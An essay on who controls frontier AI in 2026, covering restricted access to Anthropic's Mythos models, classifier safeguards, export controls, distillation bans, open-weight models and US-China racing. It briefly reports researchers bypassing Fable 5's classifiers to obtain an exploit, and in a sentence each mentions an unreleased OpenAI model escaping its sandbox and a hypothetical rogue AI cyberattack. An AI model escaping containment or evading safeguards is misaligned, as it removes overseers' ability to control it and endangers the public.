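Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June it offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is sensible if only a few can have the model, but it favours large organisations over small ones that may be just as badly defended.

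A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. One of its main safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. They also block requests to find security flaws, because both attackers and defenders would make such requests. A small company could therefore buy Fable 5 in June but couldn't use it for the work that Glasswing partners were doing with Mythos. It could still have a weaker Claude model search its code.

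On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards a general release would need, but it launched Fable 5 with them a week later, on 9 June. The company says it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that its own teams, the American and British governments and private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, so they were probably almost ready on 2 June. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic lowered its standard to launch, but a company in a hurry to win customers would hardly have chosen classifiers that annoyed so many of them. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study misuse, which it says put it at some disadvantage with customers.

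Access to the less restricted version has widened more slowly. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) that in October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access.

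A shortage of chips may have contributed to the original restriction. Mythos Preview cost about three times as much per token as the latest public model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that public model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. But if chips had been the only constraint, Anthropic could have sold Mythos to anyone willing to pay a high enough price. Instead, it chose the users and covered much of their bill.

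OpenAI's fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol is a much clearer case of scarcity. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a plan to run the model on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, but only for selected customers until OpenAI had more capacity. The ordinary version has the same abilities, so danger can't explain the difference in access.

### Would more users have fixed more software?

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone. Outsiders can therefore measure only Anthropic's own search of open-source software, the freely available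 code that much of the internet depends on.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of that search, which includes flaws of every severity and the work of several Claude models:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
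| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without the outside check, so some of them may not be real.

The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which also marks 1,654 entries as duplicates (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the number. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and Anthropic's headline count was 421. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and hadn't checked it enough. Anthropic has since corrected some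 totals. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company stopped counting many reports in November because they duplicated its other findings.

Cornelißen concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures. Even by the higher number, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Volunteer maintainers have little time, and in May some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Giving Mythos to thousands more people would have produced more reports without giving maintainers more time to handle them. For open-source software, then, the public probably lost little when Anthropic restricted the model.

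The complaint is stronger for organisations that fix their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many companies outside Glasswing have engineers who could have done the same with Mythos as those customers did with Opus. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it had offered Mythos to about 200 organisations. But any owner would have had trouble widening access, because thousands of users are much harder to vet than 200, and a single dishonest one could use the model to attack everyone else.

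A better objection is that most of the support went to people who already had engineers, while volunteers became the bottleneck. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for Mythos but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, although partners could also use the credits to write fixes. A lab can sell a model that finds flaws, but hardly anyone pays volunteers to repair code that everybody uses. This looks like a real case of use fettering, though letting more people use Mythos wouldn't have solved it.

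To help, Anthropic hired six firms to check its findings, and in October began offering free scans to open-source projects that ask for them, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck objects that these scans leave the checking to maintainers, and says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A government could pay for more maintainers regardless of who owned the model.

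### When the government decides

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that many could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people because of an ability they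 could easily find in other models.

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

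OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that, at the government's request, OpenAI first released the model on 26 June to only around 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve. OpenAI complained that this sort of process "keeps the best tools from users" and from people who defend computer networks. The administration cleared a wider launch by 8 July.

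In both cases a private company wanted to sell its model widely and a public authority stopped it. This counts strongly against the idea that AI would reach more people if private owners didn't control it. The delays lasted only 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6, so neither company's customers lost much.

Critics across the political spectrum worry more about how the government made these decisions. Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the outcome a licensing system in disguise. The Center for American Progress agrees in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and warns that a president could use such a system to give political allies early access to a new model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export law suited the order, partly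 because the government had rescinded its rule on model weights in 2025. By October the administration still hadn't published its framework. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing them with other governments.

Anthropic accepts that the government should have the power to block a dangerous release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for that power and for having independent testers examine the most powerful models, as regulators examine aircraft. He would limit the power to four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. If a restriction were based on published tests of this kind, outsiders could at least check whether it was lifted once the danger had passed.

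### Rules against copying

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor. The main target is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is common and not in itself illegal. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 also sends Claude Opus 4.8 some requests that look like distillation, as it does with requests about hacking and biology.

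Protecting profit is the better explanation for this ban, because it covers competing models even when they are harmless. A small company that used Claude's answers to train a rival assistant for filling in tax forms might take revenue from Anthropic, but it would endanger nobody. The labs can defend the ban with the usual argument for patents, that companies invest less when rivals can copy their work. That argument is awkward for them, because they trained their own models on other people's writing.

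The labs also argue that distillation is a safety risk, because a distilled copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and its developer may answer to a hostile government. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One American official told Reuters in November that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

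If safety were the labs' only concern, they could let customers distil harmless abilities and forbid the rest. That would be hard to police, but Anthropic already has classifiers that try to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

A company can give away a model's weights and still impose commercial restrictions, as Meta did. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta could publish its Llama models because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. But the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. This affected only a few giant rivals, and a company's number of users doesn't indicate whether it will misuse a model. Until 2024, the licence also prohibited using Llama's output to improve other models.

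In July 2025 Zuckerberg, citing safety, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI became more powerful. But Meta's capital spending nearly doubled that year, so it also had more to lose by giving its models away.

### How far behind are the free models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka on 3 December 2026, used benchmark scores to compare open-weight models with closed ones. It estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

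People who can't afford the best closed model, or whose access its owner refuses, can usually download something about as good a few months later. This greatly limits how much private ownership can keep from them. A critic of private ownership would have to argue that those months matter a great deal. They might to a hospital under attack, but much less to a student who wants help with an essay.

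The figures understate the loss in some ways. Running a large open model takes expensive chips, and the benchmarks may miss things that customers care about. Raschka also compared open models with closed ones sold to the public, so the gap between open models and those labs keep to themselves is presumably wider. If American officials are right about distillation, stopping it would widen the gap too, and the rules against copying could then hold AI back more than they have so far.

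A short gap also makes restrictions less effective as a safety measure. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. By the end of that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws. Withholding Mythos could therefore only give defenders more time, and the slow pace of repairs suggests that open-source projects benefited less from it than Anthropic had hoped.

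### Is the danger a sales pitch?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity. OpenAI's critics made this point about GPT-2 in 2019. In spring 2026, Altman likewise dismissed Anthropic's approach to Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report cited by Machine Herald (2026).

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic exaggerated. Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. Readers commenting on *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) also argued about whether Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

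But according to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute said that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Mozilla's experience also points to a large improvement. The programmer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, thought from the start that the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Days after Altman's remark, OpenAI restricted its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams.

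Mythos may be dangerous even if publicity about the danger helps Anthropic's sales. To show that publicity was the main motive for withholding it, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic expected to gain more from the attention than it lost by not selling Mythos for two months, and nobody has produced any. Anthropic also kept selling its less dangerous models, which fits its stated reason for withholding Mythos.

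The charge of seeking market power is harder to dismiss. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's safeguards, and it wants laws based on such standards. Large companies can usually bear the cost of testing more easily than small ones. Amodei would require tests only for models above a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt most small developers but not those trying to catch up. But Anthropic has warned about dangerous models, and opposing rules for them would have been odd, so its support for regulation doesn't tell us much about its motives.

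### What labs keep for themselves

A lab can keep using a model it won't sell. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company had several new models in that period, so Mythos Preview can't account for all of the increase. But while outsiders had little or no access to Anthropic's best models, those models were probably doing more and more of the work of building their successors.

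A lab can restrict a release and still be racing. The restriction may even help it race, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use and may not know how good it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities also make it harder for firms to slow down together. Anthropic was careful to withhold Mythos from the public, but that is little evidence of how careful it was with the model inside the company. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that it could lose sight of what happens in its own operations as it relies more on Claude. The model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in August was also unreleased. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research, which is one of the few measures aimed at the danger from unreleased models inside a lab.

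Labs may also withhold what their unreleased models discover. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing such models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the announcement, and they refused to name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the public was in no immediate danger and newer American standards were unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

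Mathematicians would normally publish a result like this, and keeping it secret will slow down anyone who could have built on it. But a public laboratory would also be unlikely to publish a way to break codes that people still use. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Once most of the internet has switched too, danger will no longer be a good reason for the companies to keep their methods secret.

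## Would other owners have acted differently?

People who think capitalism holds AI back must believe that some other feasible owner would do better with it, and those who blame capitalism for the race must believe that other owners would race less. Nobody can rerun the years since 2022 with a publicly owned OpenAI, so the closest available comparisons are the models that public institutions have built, the Chinese labs, and the record of governments that competed over other dangerous technologies.

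### What public institutions have built

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, a project called BigScience released BLOOM, a language model it had trained on a French government supercomputer. More than 1,000 researchers took part, many as volunteers, and the private company Hugging Face coordinated them. BigScience valued the computing at $2–5 million. Anyone could download the weights under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses.

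BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3 and arrived two years later. Its weights took up about 350 gigabytes of memory, too much for four of the best chips of the time, so few people could run it. ChatGPT's weights were secret, but anyone could use it for free, and tens of millions of people soon did. By G. A. Cohen's net measure, OpenAI's closed model did far better than the open public one, partly because BigScience had no money to serve millions of people.

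Switzerland's Apertus followed in September 2025. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders still called it the best example of AI developed in the democratic public interest in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. The team published its methods as well as the weights, and trained the model on text in more than 1,000 languages. A company looking for paying customers has little reason to do that, so Apertus is good evidence that a public owner would develop AI differently. A larger commercial model may still answer better in a language such as Amharic because it is more capable.

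Money and chips explain only part of the gap between public and private models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight in use for each token of text. BLOOM had 176 billion weights and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 176 billion × 366 billion, or about 4 × 10²³ operations. The table also includes GPT-4, DeepSeek's V3 model and the larger version of Apertus.

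| | BLOOM (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Apertus (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | French state | Private investors | Hedge fund | Swiss public institutions |
| Approximate training cost | $2–5 million | $100 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Training operations | 4 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Weights | Free to download | Secret | Free to download | Free to download |
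| Standing at release | Behind the leaders | Leader | Close to the leaders | Well behind the leaders |

The cost figures for DeepSeek and Apertus assume a rent of $2 per chip per hour and leave out salaries and failed experiments. The Swiss team behind Apertus used about twice as much computing as DeepSeek and got a weaker model. It had made its task harder by excluding websites whose owners objected to AI training and by covering many languages. DeepSeek's engineers had also found a more efficient design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token.

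Neither public project was independent of private business. *Apertus* (2025), the paper describing the Swiss model, thanks Hugging Face and the telecoms company Swisscom. More importantly for the claim that labs are racing recklessly, neither project came near the frontier. No manager at BigScience or in Switzerland had to decide whether to release a dangerous model while a rival was catching up. The projects' good behaviour therefore doesn't show that a publicly owned OpenAI would have been more careful.

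Public computing programmes are small too. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, cost £225 million. The four big American data-centre builders spent about that much every three hours in the third quarter of 2026. The American government's pilot scheme for sharing computing power with researchers, launched in 2024, relied on donations from companies, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for several much larger centres, but it counted on private investors for part of the money.

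Governments could spend far more than this, but none has. The public laboratory that some critics say would have built better AI is therefore still hypothetical.

### Are Chinese labs a different kind of owner?

Chinese and American AI developers differ less in ownership than Schneier and Sanders suggest when they credit China's "different political and economic system" with producing smaller, cheaper models that developers give away. A hedge fund finances DeepSeek, Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and Moonshot has raised money from venture capitalists and larger technology companies. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years, a commercial investment, though much smaller than its American competitors'.

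In China, the state mostly directs AI companies. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering certain chatbots to the Chinese public, and officials check for forbidden political content as well as other dangers. According to Schneier and Sanders, China is also encouraging its technology giants to build lean, open models that run on older chips, hoping the models will be widely used and perhaps increase the country's influence.

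So the Chinese labs are a poor test of public ownership, but they are a good test of the claim that private companies must keep their weights secret to survive. Companies can evidently survive without doing so, at least when they trail the leaders by only a few months and have other reasons to want users. Alibaba, for instance, sells the cloud computing on which customers run its models. Nobody has yet shown that a company could lead the field while giving everything away. And if American officials are right about distillation, some of the Chinese labs' progress came from the closed models.

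Sharing weights isn't the same as being careful, because a lab can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Sharing weights also differs from open source in Gan's model, where labs slow down because they publish every finding at once.

### Does capitalism build AI faster?

Lovely's 2024 article blamed capitalism for the race. One reply argues that buying more chips drives much of AI's progress, and that capitalism lets people own chips and keep the income from them. Companies that expect AI to be very profitable therefore buy as many as they can. A planned economy could decide to spend 20 per cent of national income on chips, but the officials making that decision would gain hardly more from it than any other citizen, so they would have little reason to push for it.

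The spending figures support this argument. The four American companies forecast spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, more than 2 per cent of American national income. The Congressional Research Service has estimated that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4 per cent of it in its most expensive year.

But the argument leaves out that officials who can't profit from a technology may still fear an enemy getting it first, as those two programmes also show. And the Swiss comparison with DeepSeek suggests that the number of chips isn't the only thing that matters.

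If the argument is right, it counts against the idea of development fettering and supports the racing diagnosis. Someone who thinks fast AI is dangerous can accept every step and conclude that governments should rein in capitalism. In the discussion of Lovely's article, one person who accepted the argument still doubted that the economic system makes enough difference to be the best way to think about extinction.

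Making good use of AI also depends on more than speed. Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend longer with each patient, or the managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. They also complain that labs train models to flatter users and sound confident because users like it. A cooperative clinic might well choose longer appointments. A public chatbot might not flatter users any less, though, since a minister who had to justify its budget would want it to be popular.

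They conclude that people should steer AI rather than slow it down, but that doesn't address the problem of control. OpenAI's escaped model would have been just as hard to contain if the company had paid higher taxes and shared its profits.

### Would governments race without private profit?

Governments would have reasons to want the best AI even if no lab had shareholders. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* lists battlefield decisions, military logistics, autonomous weapons and an advantage in cyberwar.

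*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country racing to superintelligence might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. It quotes three other writers, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, who fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government that thinks this way has an enmity close to 1. Musk, by contrast, rents chips to his competitor Anthropic. A race between states could therefore be more dangerous than one between companies.

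Two government weapons programmes are strong evidence that abolishing private profit doesn't end racing, although they are only roughly comparable to AI labs, which are businesses with customers. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany wasn't close to building one, yet the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving over it. The Soviet Union had no private arms companies, but it ran a reckless secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk let anthrax spores escape, and more than 60 people died.

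American AI policy since 2025 sounds like a race. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank (NIPP, 2026). Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on AI exports two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation.

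Rendall and colleagues, however, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, or clear signs of such an aim in what China does or says in public. They cite the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, state rivalry isn't a wholly separate explanation from profit, because companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to encourage that story. But the Chinese government could be hiding its aims, and Rendall and colleagues admit that American talk of a race may push China into one.

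Judging by the labs' conduct, China has influenced them less than their leaders say. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that lab leaders often say China leaves them no choice, although the fiercest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from other labs in their own group. Google launched Bard in response to OpenAI, which declared its code red because of Google. The best counterexample is DeepSeek, whose success in January 2025 led Altman to promise that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but he was responding to a private company's popular product.

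### Who is holding back Chinese AI?

American chip controls are the clearest restraint on China's productive forces in this record. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to Babic and Wong (2026), who consider "AI race" a misnomer. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department restricted chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

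US export controls on AI chips are development fettering by G. A. Cohen's definition, since Chinese AI would grow faster under ordinary trade, which is a feasible alternative. But private ownership doesn't cause the restriction. The controls apply whoever owns the Chinese lab, and they cost Nvidia sales. A Marxist can reply that governments protect their national capital as a whole, even at one company's expense, and that Anthropic gains from controls its chief executive has called for. The point about Anthropic is fair, but a socialist government in Washington that feared Chinese weapons would have the same reason to restrict the exports.

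The controls may not hold China back for long. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only push the country towards self-sufficiency.

Amodei defends the export controls by arguing that they slow China down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer far ahead of its rivals takes more care. But American labs can use a lead over China for safety work only if they aren't also trying to beat each other.

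### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Earlier attempts to reach an understanding achieved little. Talks in Geneva in 2024 made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, and diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that their statement was brief and not binding.

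In September 2026, around Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump, even as he publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's official list of results includes a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China Military, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

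Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions made with AI, and that no AI should launch major military action by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how this would work. The day they met, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding safety harder to ignore as the race speeds up. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders did not resolve their dispute over chips.

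An incident channel would be worth having because it could keep either government from mistaking a rogue AI's cyberattack for an act of war. But neither meeting set any limit on how fast labs in either country may train or release models, and Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead.

### Which changes would affect speed, and which access?

Proposals to change who owns or oversees AI often have different aims, and some would make one of the two problems worse.

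| Proposal | Effect on the race | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Public laboratories alongside private ones | Little, unless they reach the frontier and add a competitor | Wider, especially for users who can't pay |
| A national crash programme | Faster | Probably narrower, because of military secrecy |
| An international laboratory with a monopoly | Slower, if every major power joins | Depends on its members |
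| A public regulator | Slower, if it can limit training as well as releases | Narrower for dangerous models, wider if it can order access |
| Clearer antitrust rules for cooperation on safety | Slower, if they agree to pause | Little, or narrower during a pause |
| Taxing and redistributing AI profits | Little | Wider benefits rather than wider use |

Public ownership could speed AI up. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Anyone who wants public ownership for safety therefore has to say what goals the public laboratory would be given. *Science*'s editorial *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025) emphasises the goals of aligning AI with public values and making it democratically accountable.

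An international laboratory is the only proposal in the table that could remove both commercial and national rivalry. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* suggests CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for pooling money, sharing equipment and overseeing dangerous work. But CERN has no monopoly on physics, and nobody expects its discoveries to win a war. Rendall and colleagues compare a research monopoly to the failed American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They also expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would make any monopoly hard to keep. They think joint research on safety is more likely to succeed, because it would help whoever builds superintelligence first.

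A regulator needs much less agreement. It can apply one rule to every lab in a country without buying any of them, so slowing the race doesn't require abolishing private ownership. But a regulator wouldn't necessarily widen access. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 shows how quickly a government can take a model away from the public, and a regulator that only blocks releases would do nothing for people who can't afford the models it approves.

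Private labs already work together a little on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models, and six companies share some information through a nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from doing more, such as reporting accidents to one another, pooling chips for safety research or pausing when a model crosses an agreed threshold. An agreed pause is the most useful of these for countering a race, but probably the riskiest legally, since competitors who agree to produce less look like a cartel. Felstead wants Congress or regulators to define what is allowed, and cites Anthropic's 2024 request for such guidance.

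Schneier and Sanders want strong enforcement of the same antitrust laws to stop a few companies from gaining too much power. Breaking up or restraining the largest companies might lower prices and spread control more widely. But it could also leave more labs racing, each with a smaller lead to give up and more reason to fear that an agreement to slow down would be challenged in court.
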